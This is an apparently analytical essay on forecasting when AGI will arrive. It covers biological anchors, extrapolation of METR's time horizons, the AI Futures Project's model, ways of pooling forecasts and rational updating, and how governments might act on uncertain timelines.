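Many forecasters use a partial model to estimate when AGI will arrive without a theory of intelligence. They pick something they can measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, estimate how fast it is growing, and choose the level at which they expect AGI to arrive. Past data help them estimate the growth rate but are much less useful for choosing the level, since nobody has an AGI to measure.

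### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimates when a developer could afford the computing power to train transformative AI. It bases the amount needed on the human brain and its evolution.

Cotra started with how much computing a brain does. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had reviewed the neuroscience and thought that $10^{15}$ operations a second (each a single addition or multiplication) would probably be enough to match a brain, though he considered anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible. She guessed that a transformative system would need about $10^{16}$, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's.

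Training a system takes far more computation than running it for a second. Cotra did not know which biological process training most resembles, so she used six estimates of the computation needed and weighted each.

| Anchor | How it sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | Extrapolation from existing neural networks, with feedback after seconds or minutes of work | 20% |
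| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first ones evolved, about $10^{41}$ operations | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these was high enough.

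The lifetime figure is $10^{15}$ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years. The evolution figure is $10^{17}$ times larger. The three horizon anchors fall between these two. Each multiplies the computing a system does per second by the number of seconds it works before it gets feedback, and by the number of examples it needs. If a system has to work for 15 minutes before it gets feedback, training takes about a thousand times as much computing as it would with feedback every second. A theory of intelligence might show which horizon general intelligence requires, but Cotra had to guess, so she spread her weights across all three.

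She then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1% of American GDP. Over ten years, computing becomes 16 times cheaper, the amount needed falls by a factor of about 16 and spending rises 32-fold, so developers can afford a task about 8,000 times as demanding. An 8,000-fold error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by only about ten years, or more once spending reaches its limit. Anchors so far apart could thus still produce a usable forecast, with a median of around 2050.

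In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Progress in some areas had been faster than she expected, and she had seen no strong sign that current methods were failing. But she had also changed her assumptions. She now used a lower threshold, AI that could automate much of AI research, and thought training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough. Someone who saw only the two medians could easily have attributed the whole change to new evidence.

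### Is the brain relevant to the date?

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's estimates were almost no help in predicting when AGI would arrive. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argued that machines will use computing power so differently from brains that the amount a brain uses is irrelevant. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

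Yudkowsky argued that how much computing AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and that a new idea can cut that amount suddenly. Cotra's model can't capture such a drop because it assumes the amount halves smoothly over time. He also noted that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky did not offer a better distribution, though he expected AGI well before Cotra's median date.

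Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough limits than for predicting the year AGI would arrive. If a search as large as evolution's would be enough to produce AGI, engineers who can aim at a goal should need less computation, which makes it hard to argue that a lack of computing power will delay AGI for centuries. This seems right, but a rough upper limit is compatible with both Yudkowsky's view and Cotra's.

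The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because neural networks have improved fairly predictably with more computing, but not in the same way with more electricity. But outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about 20 times the $10^{24}$ operations in the lifetime anchor, and GPT-4 was not AGI. This doesn't refute Cotra's model, because she raised that anchor substantially before using it and gave it only 5% of the weight, but it does show that matching a brain's lifetime of computing is not sufficient for AGI.

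### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon is based on what AI systems can do, which makes it more direct than a comparison with brains. METR could not find one benchmark that was easy enough for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR instead combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a programmer a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by timing skilled people, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its horizon, usually the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

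If the horizon is $h$ now and doubles every $d$ months, the time until it reaches a target $H$ is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The table starts from that figure and uses two doubling times, one of four months based on recent estimates and one of 196.5 days based on METR's trend since 2019.

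| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

The starting point is also uncertain. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with few failures to measure. If the time horizon doubles every four months, starting from 5 hours rather than 66 delays every target by about 15 months.

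Marcus criticised the 50% bar as arbitrary, and the choice of bar matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on an AI's work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this earlier model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. That gap is 3.4 doublings, so a forecaster who requires 80% should expect models to reach each target about 14 months later, if both horizons grow at the same rate. Many jobs need much better than 80%. METR has a statistical reason to measure at 50%, because a test can locate that point more precisely than the point where a model almost never fails. This doesn't show that a system is ready for use at 50%.

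The most serious problem is that nobody knows which task length amounts to AGI. A work-month might be enough if people do long projects as a series of shorter pieces. If AGI has to learn a job over several years, even a work-year might be too little. And if the missing ability is one that software tasks hardly use, such as handling unfamiliar objects, no horizon on these tasks would be enough.

### Longer tasks and real work

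In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November it added longer and more open-ended tasks and published its new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

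This fits the faster column of the table. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every four months, the horizon should have reached 40 hours in early September, just when OpenAI released Astra. At the slower rate, it would have reached 40 hours in January 2027. The match is weaker than it looks, because the tasks have changed and METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the new ones.

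METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. That is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear.

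In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the extrapolations with figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that on real research work, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for badly specified tasks. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

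Part of the gap was expected. METR times people who are skilled but new to the problem, and a specialist who knows the code might finish ten times faster. A factor of 33 is also about five doublings, so if real work improved as fast as the benchmark, performance on it would lag by about 20 months. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Staff may be giving better models harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a shortfall at the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models did Epoch's real tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

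The internal figures are probably the better guide to what AI systems can do today. But they cover less than a year, and companies may define tasks and success differently, so they are a poor basis for a long extrapolation.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, feeds several such quantities into a simulation. The main one is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It grows as companies buy chips and researchers improve the algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research, effective compute grows faster, which produces better AI systems and speeds up the research again.

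The forecaster must estimate when this loop reaches certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research. The last is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is how the group defines AGI. In the original version, the user chose a METR horizon for the Automated Coder, and the program calculated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

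The AI Futures Project published this version on 31 December 2025, with dates several years later than those from its previous model, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, had already treated Kokotajlo's later dates that autumn as a concession, and wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term.

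Three months later, in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements and results for three new models. Another was that he had lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

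A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours that April. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the wait from then would be:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year | 57 months | 42 months |

The faster doubling takes 18 months off the wait for a three-year horizon, and the lower requirement then removes another six. Data supported the larger change, though choosing a current doubling time from a few noisy points also takes judgement. The six months came from an opinion about what an Automated Coder needs, which no measurement could have settled. Even the shortest wait in the table ends in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The rest of the difference comes from his expectation that doublings will speed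 up.

### A trend that reaches infinity

In many of the simulations for *AI 2027*, the forecasters assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $d$ months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = 10d.$$

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. In a 2025 critique of the model, titotal pointed out that the starting horizon then hardly matters. A system that can do only one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon in the same 50 months as one that can do a week's work. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and Lifland's team accepted some of the critique's other points.

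A reasonable argument supports some curve of this kind. If an AI system outperforms people on projects of every length, its horizon is infinite by METR's definition, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. A manager who can run a four-year project may also need few new skills to run an eight-year one, so later doublings could be easier than early ones. But the argument doesn't show how much easier. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the total is $20d$, or 100 months, and the forecast moves more than four years later. A few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to determine which rate is right.

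In August 2026 the group acknowledged this weakness, saying that it did not know what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff had put theirs at about 4, and a participant in the forum thread *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* guessed about 1.75 for research engineering. Starting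 from 1.75 delays the date by two months, while starting from 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit, delays it by almost two years.

The new methods moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him much the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became a little more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for every method and already had a date in mind, though he tried not to look at the results while choosing.

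### Back to 2027

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their response "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build ever better successors. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the contributors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

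New evidence drove this revision more than it drove earlier ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

METR was much less sure how far the scores reflected a real improvement, or how much AI had contributed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If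 that share applies across METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, AI's contribution alone would have made progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. The low end would be a useful productivity gain, while the high end would suggest the feedback loop was already strong.

Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster. But it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI, and the November forecasts depend heavily on AI's share.

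Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same acceleration.

The forecasts also require AI systems to take over the parts of research that people still do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had handed most of the coding to AI, but that people still set the broad direction of research and made the major decisions. Choosing which experiments are worth running takes the sort of judgement that models did badly on in METR's newer tests. If that skill improves along with coding, a superhuman researcher could follow the Automated Coder quickly. If it depends on something current training doesn't teach, the loop could stall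 with people still choosing the experiments.

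## Combining the evidence into a forecast and acting on it

The sources disagree widely about the next ten years. Davidson's method gives AGI a few per cent chance in that period, surveys have medians in the 2040s and 2050s, and some people who build models expect the decisive step in 2027. Before combining these forecasts, a forecaster has to restate them using one definition of AGI and the same set of dates. For example, if a survey reports only a median year, the forecaster has to estimate the probability it implies for 2035.

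Averaging probabilities works better than averaging years. Suppose one model predicts AGI around 2030, another predicts it around 2090, and both seem equally good. Averaging the years gives 2060, which neither model supports. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance of AGI around 2030, which is what someone who can't choose between the models should expect.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

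Suppose three forecasters give AGI by 2035 a probability of 10%, 30% and 70%. The ordinary average is 36.7%. The main alternative is to convert each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back:

$$\left(\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.481, \qquad \frac{0.481}{1.481} \approx 32.5\%.$$

The two methods nearly agree here, but they differ widely when one forecast is extreme. If the lowest forecast is 0.01% instead of 10%, the average is 33.3% and the geometric method gives 4.4%. If that forecast drops to 0.001%, the average stays at 33.3% but the geometric result falls to 2.1%.

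The right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions under which each pooling method gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and you don't know which. That fits models with incompatible assumptions, such as one in which scaling is enough and one in which AGI needs a new idea. Geometric pooling is correct when the forecasts repeat the same evidence, among other cases. It is a reasonable choice for combining the overall opinions of people who have all seen much the same charts.

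Geometric pooling also gives a single confident sceptic great influence. That influence is justified if the sceptic knows something the others don't, but the formula gives it either way. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, geometric pooling had a slightly better Brier score than averaging, 0.116 against 0.122. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved both methods' scores by more than this difference.

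Both methods can be wrong when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. Both methods give 30%, but someone with all the evidence should be at 62%, because each piece multiplies the odds by almost four. AGI forecasters seldom have independent evidence, so two forecasts of 30% rarely justify a higher number.

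### Why 1,580 opinions may count as five

AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses in its latest survey. If the respondents' errors were independent, the guesses that were too early would mostly cancel those that were too late. But shared errors don't cancel, so if most researchers overestimate how far scaling can go, surveying more of them won't correct the mistake.

Suppose each of $n$ forecasts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

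$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,580 opinions are worth about five independent ones. Twenty opinions are already worth 4.2, and adding respondents can never raise the total above $1/\rho$, which is five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also concluded that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

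Nobody knows how correlated researchers' errors about AGI dates are, because nobody can measure those errors until AGI arrives. If the correlation is 0.05, a large survey is about as informative as 20 independent opinions, and if it is 0.5, about two. A large sample still shows accurately what researchers think, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the effect on language models by asking them to estimate quantities that can only be guessed at roughly. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When the models debated their answers for three rounds, they disagreed 93% less but kept almost all of their shared error. Researchers surely differ from each other more than copies of one model do, so averaging should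 help them more. But the debates illustrate how a group can reach agreement without becoming more accurate.

People can do the same. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), when forecasters see each other's predictions, their own become more similar and the group can become less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds the newer concern that many forecasters now privately consult the same AI system.

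Different methods can share errors too. Someone forecasting on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models before answering, and everyone has seen the same product releases. Sarma and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the independence of surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power when they treat their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. Elsewhere in their review, they warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

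### Which experts deserve more weight

A forecaster could give more weight to experts who have a good record, little reason to exaggerate, or access to information that others lack, but few experts have all three. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups' dates for AGI. The groups define AGI differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

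| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Access and knowledge | Incentives and selection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | See systems before release | Have to raise money, and chose to work on AGI | Among the most accurate on recent progress, but too optimistic |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology | Less selected than company leaders | Inconsistent answers, some already too late |
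| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | 2029 | Mixed | Unusually interested in AI | Good on near-term events |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | About 2047 | Know less about AI | Not selected for interest in AI | Good on near-term events, but wrong about growth in training compute |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Know more about AI than most forecasters | More likely to think AI is important | Extremely good on near-term events |

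80,000 Hours gives every group some weight and concludes that expert opinion doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030. That is fair, but it leaves open how much weight each group should get. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, because nobody knows whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for this question.

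An incentive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but not worthless. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within five years if it really is that close, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a listener who started at 20% should move to 27%. If the executive would make the prediction either way, the listener's estimate shouldn't change.

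The groups also overlap. Lifland is one of Samotsvety's leaders too, so a forecaster who counts Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project as separate sources is partly counting him twice. There is no good way to set the weights, so it makes sense to try several sets and report the range if the answer changes a lot.

### A reserve for models nobody has proposed

Every model in the mixture could be wrong, so some forecasters reserve some probability for that case. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves the last 25% for later dates, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some intelligent people expect much slower progress.

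Putting the whole reserve on late dates assumes that any surprise will be a delay. A model nobody has proposed could also bring AGI sooner, as a cheap new training method would. A more neutral choice is to give the reserve the starting probability from before the forecaster looked at any models. If the reserve is $r$, the forecast is

$$P = (1-r)\,P_{\text{models}} + r\,P_{\text{prior}}.$$

With a reserve of 20% and a prior of 5%, the forecast can't go above 81% or below 1%, whatever probability the models give. No calculation can determine how large the reserve should be. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had the best plan available in 1955 and were badly wrong, which is a reason to make the reserve more than a token amount.

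### What a run of earlier dates shows

A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a known direction. If you expect that next year you will give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, you already have reason to give it 40% now. In symbols,

$$P_{\text{now}} = E\left[P_{\text{next year}}\right].$$

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but not to a median year. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The forecaster can be 95% sure of making that revision and still be coherent. By contrast, the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is 37% at the end of 2026. A year later it will be 34% if AGI hasn't arrived and 100% if it has, and the average of those two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 37%.

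Without new evidence, median dates should therefore drift slowly later. Instead, the AI Impacts median for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. New evidence is the obvious explanation, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can also move because different people answer, even if no member changes their mind.

Slow updating would also produce a run of earlier dates. Suppose news should move a forecaster from 20% to 40%, but each year they close only a quarter of the remaining gap. They will say 25%, then 29%, then 32%, and anyone watching could predict the next change. In herding, people change their forecasts because others have, so one piece of news can look like many separate changes of mind.

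These explanations are hard to distinguish using only the dates. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved that any series of expected values, however erratic or one-sided, could come from a perfectly rational forecaster, because an outsider doesn't know how large the surprises could have been. A series of probabilities for a single yes-or-no event is easier to test. Augenblick and Rabin add up the squared changes in the probability $p$ and call the total "movement". For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in $p(1-p)$, their measure of uncertainty.

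If someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 40%, then to 15%, 45% and 20%, the movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 0.305. The uncertainty at the start was $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and a coherent forecaster's movement should average no more than that, even if we follow the forecast until the question is settled. A coherent forecaster could still move this much by chance, but at most 30% of the time ($0.09 / 0.305$).

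When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% too much movement. Those forecasters were overreacting, if anything, so we shouldn't assume that AGI forecasters update too slowly. Individual AGI forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction either. The people tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* mostly moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Slow updating doesn't explain these reversals, but either shared news or herding would lead many people to change direction at the same time.

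*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters keep their probability distributions in public files and explain every change. Readers could then check whether ten people changed their forecasts because of ten separate observations or because of one influential post.

Someone who expects the next survey to give an earlier date just because the last few did ought to say what evidence the respondents have not yet taken into account. If that evidence already exists, the forecaster should use it now.

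### What would lengthen or shorten a timeline

An observation should change a forecast only if it is surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. In May 2026, METR put the longest tasks a model could complete at that success rate at 3.1 hours. Even if that length doubles only every seven months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027. Passing eight hours that early should shorten the timeline of anyone who relied on the panel, but someone who had already extrapolated METR's trend would learn very little from it.

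Steady progress can be a reason to raise a forecast or to lower it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered the probability of full automation of AI research in the near future because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. The forecaster acknowledged that steady progress might make the trend more trustworthy, and so raise the probability for 2033, but gave more weight to the lack of unusually fast progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because AI systems had finished very large software projects.

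The observations below would matter most to someone who is unsure whether today's methods are enough.

| Observation | Effect on the timeline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models do well on research tasks that call for judgement | Shorter | Their newest scores are weakest there |
| A system learns a job over months and retains what it learns | Shorter | Many researchers think continuous learning is missing |
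| Success on companies' real work rises as fast as benchmark scores | Shorter | The benchmarks would then be a better guide |
| Progress slows while spending on chips keeps growing | Longer | Scaling would be giving diminishing returns |
| Developers can't get enough chips or power | Longer | Alexander expects a shortage of computing around 2028 |
| AI writes nearly all the code, but research goes no faster | Longer | The bottleneck would be something other than coding |

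A forecaster should write such a list before the results come in, because afterwards it is easy to explain why one expected them all along.

### A worked forecast for 2035

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2035. The numbers in this example are illustrative, though most come from the sources.

The prior is 5%, roughly what Davidson's method gives when it counts researchers' effort. The original analysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies 20% by 2039, and perhaps 15% by 2035. The forecaster settles on 20%.

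Suppose the model, which extrapolates METR's time horizon, gives AGI a 65% chance by 2032, 80% by 2035 and 90% by 2042. Events in *AI 2027* came at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the forecaster corrects for past error by lengthening every wait in the model by half. The 65% chance of AGI within six years becomes a 65% chance within nine, which lowers the probability for 2035 from 80% to 65%. The survey needs no such correction, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace of narrow milestones.

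Since the sources rest on different assumptions, the forecaster averages the probabilities. The survey and the model get 40% each, and the prior gets the other 20% as a reserve:

$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 65\% = 35\%.$$

Repeating this for later dates gives a rough distribution.

| By the end of | Prior | Survey | Corrected model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
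| 2050 | 10% | 45% | 90% | 56% |
| 2100 | 20% | 80% | 95% | 74% |

The median is around 2046, and AGI has a 26% chance of coming after 2100 or never.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Value used | Alternatives | Forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 1% to 10% | 34% to 36% |
| Survey | 20% | 10% to 30% | 31% to 39% |
| Correction to the model's waits | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long to none | 31% to 41% |
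| Weight on the model, taken from or given to the survey | 40% | 20% to 60% | 26% to 44% |
| Corrected model | 65% | 20% to 90% | 17% to 45% |

The prior hardly changes the forecast, although people argue about it at length. It would matter more with geometric pooling, which lowers the main forecast to 29%, or to 23% if the prior is 1%. The model and its weight matter most, and both depend on whether completing longer software tasks brings a system closer to general intelligence. We could settle that with a theory of intelligence. A sceptic who chooses the lowest value in every row except the correction, which the last row already includes, gets 10%, and an enthusiast who chooses the highest values gets 62%.

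The weights given to each source mattered less in 2021. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compared similar sources that year and concluded that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was "more than 10%". A survey gave about 20%, Cotra's biological anchors gave more than 10% and Davidson's prior gave 8%, so almost any weights would have supported that conclusion. Models' forecasts have since moved much further from the priors, so forecasters now have to decide how far to trust the models.

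### Acting when nobody agrees on the forecast

A government that can't choose between 10% and 62% still has to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues advise it to build scenarios from forecasts and prepare for those that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans. They also want officials to name in advance the events that would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI will arrive late.

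METR's newest results reach tasks of about a work week, so the first example is only one or two doublings of task length away. Officials would need to set the success rate and choose a judge in advance to avoid another dispute like the one over Astra.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that put a policy into effect automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much. People dispute what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. So a trigger should start a review and leave the decision open. Officials might then hold the review, disagree and do nothing. They could make this less likely by agreeing beforehand who must meet, how soon, and which measures will be ready to adopt.

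Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should depend on what a system can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but a government has to start setting up retraining and better unemployment insurance earlier, because that takes years.

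If governments wait for experts to agree before acting, they might wait decades. Karnofsky points out that no established field studies AI timelines. The question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or qualification makes someone an expert in all of them. He understands the worry that the people who discuss timelines are a small, insular group telling themselves an exciting story. But he thinks anyone who always waits for consensus will never be early to anything important, and he compares waiting in this case to ignoring the early signs of Covid-19 because they didn't fit a familiar pattern. He adds that critics are more likely to find a fatal flaw in an argument if people take it seriously.

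These are good reasons to investigate and publish, but weaker reasons to adopt any particular policy, because a policy can do harm if the forecast is wrong. Karnofsky also helped to run the organisation that produced many of the reports he relied on, as he acknowledges. He had sent most of them to outside reviewers, which helps, but reviews done at a sponsor's request can't replace scrutiny by an independent field of researchers.

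Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of acting too soon. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that people gave up on. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. If the possible catastrophe is bad enough, people can use it to justify almost any amount of precaution.

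A government can decide when to start a measure by comparing how long it takes to prepare with how much warning there is likely to be. If a public team able to test advanced AI systems takes three years to build, and the clearest warning comes a year before AGI, waiting for the warning makes the team two years late. The team would be useful even if AGI were decades away, so the government can start building it whether the chance of AGI by 2035 is 10% or 62%. Officials can draft a strict licensing scheme now and bring it into force within months, but it would burden small developers from the first day, so the case for waiting until a trigger is met is much stronger.
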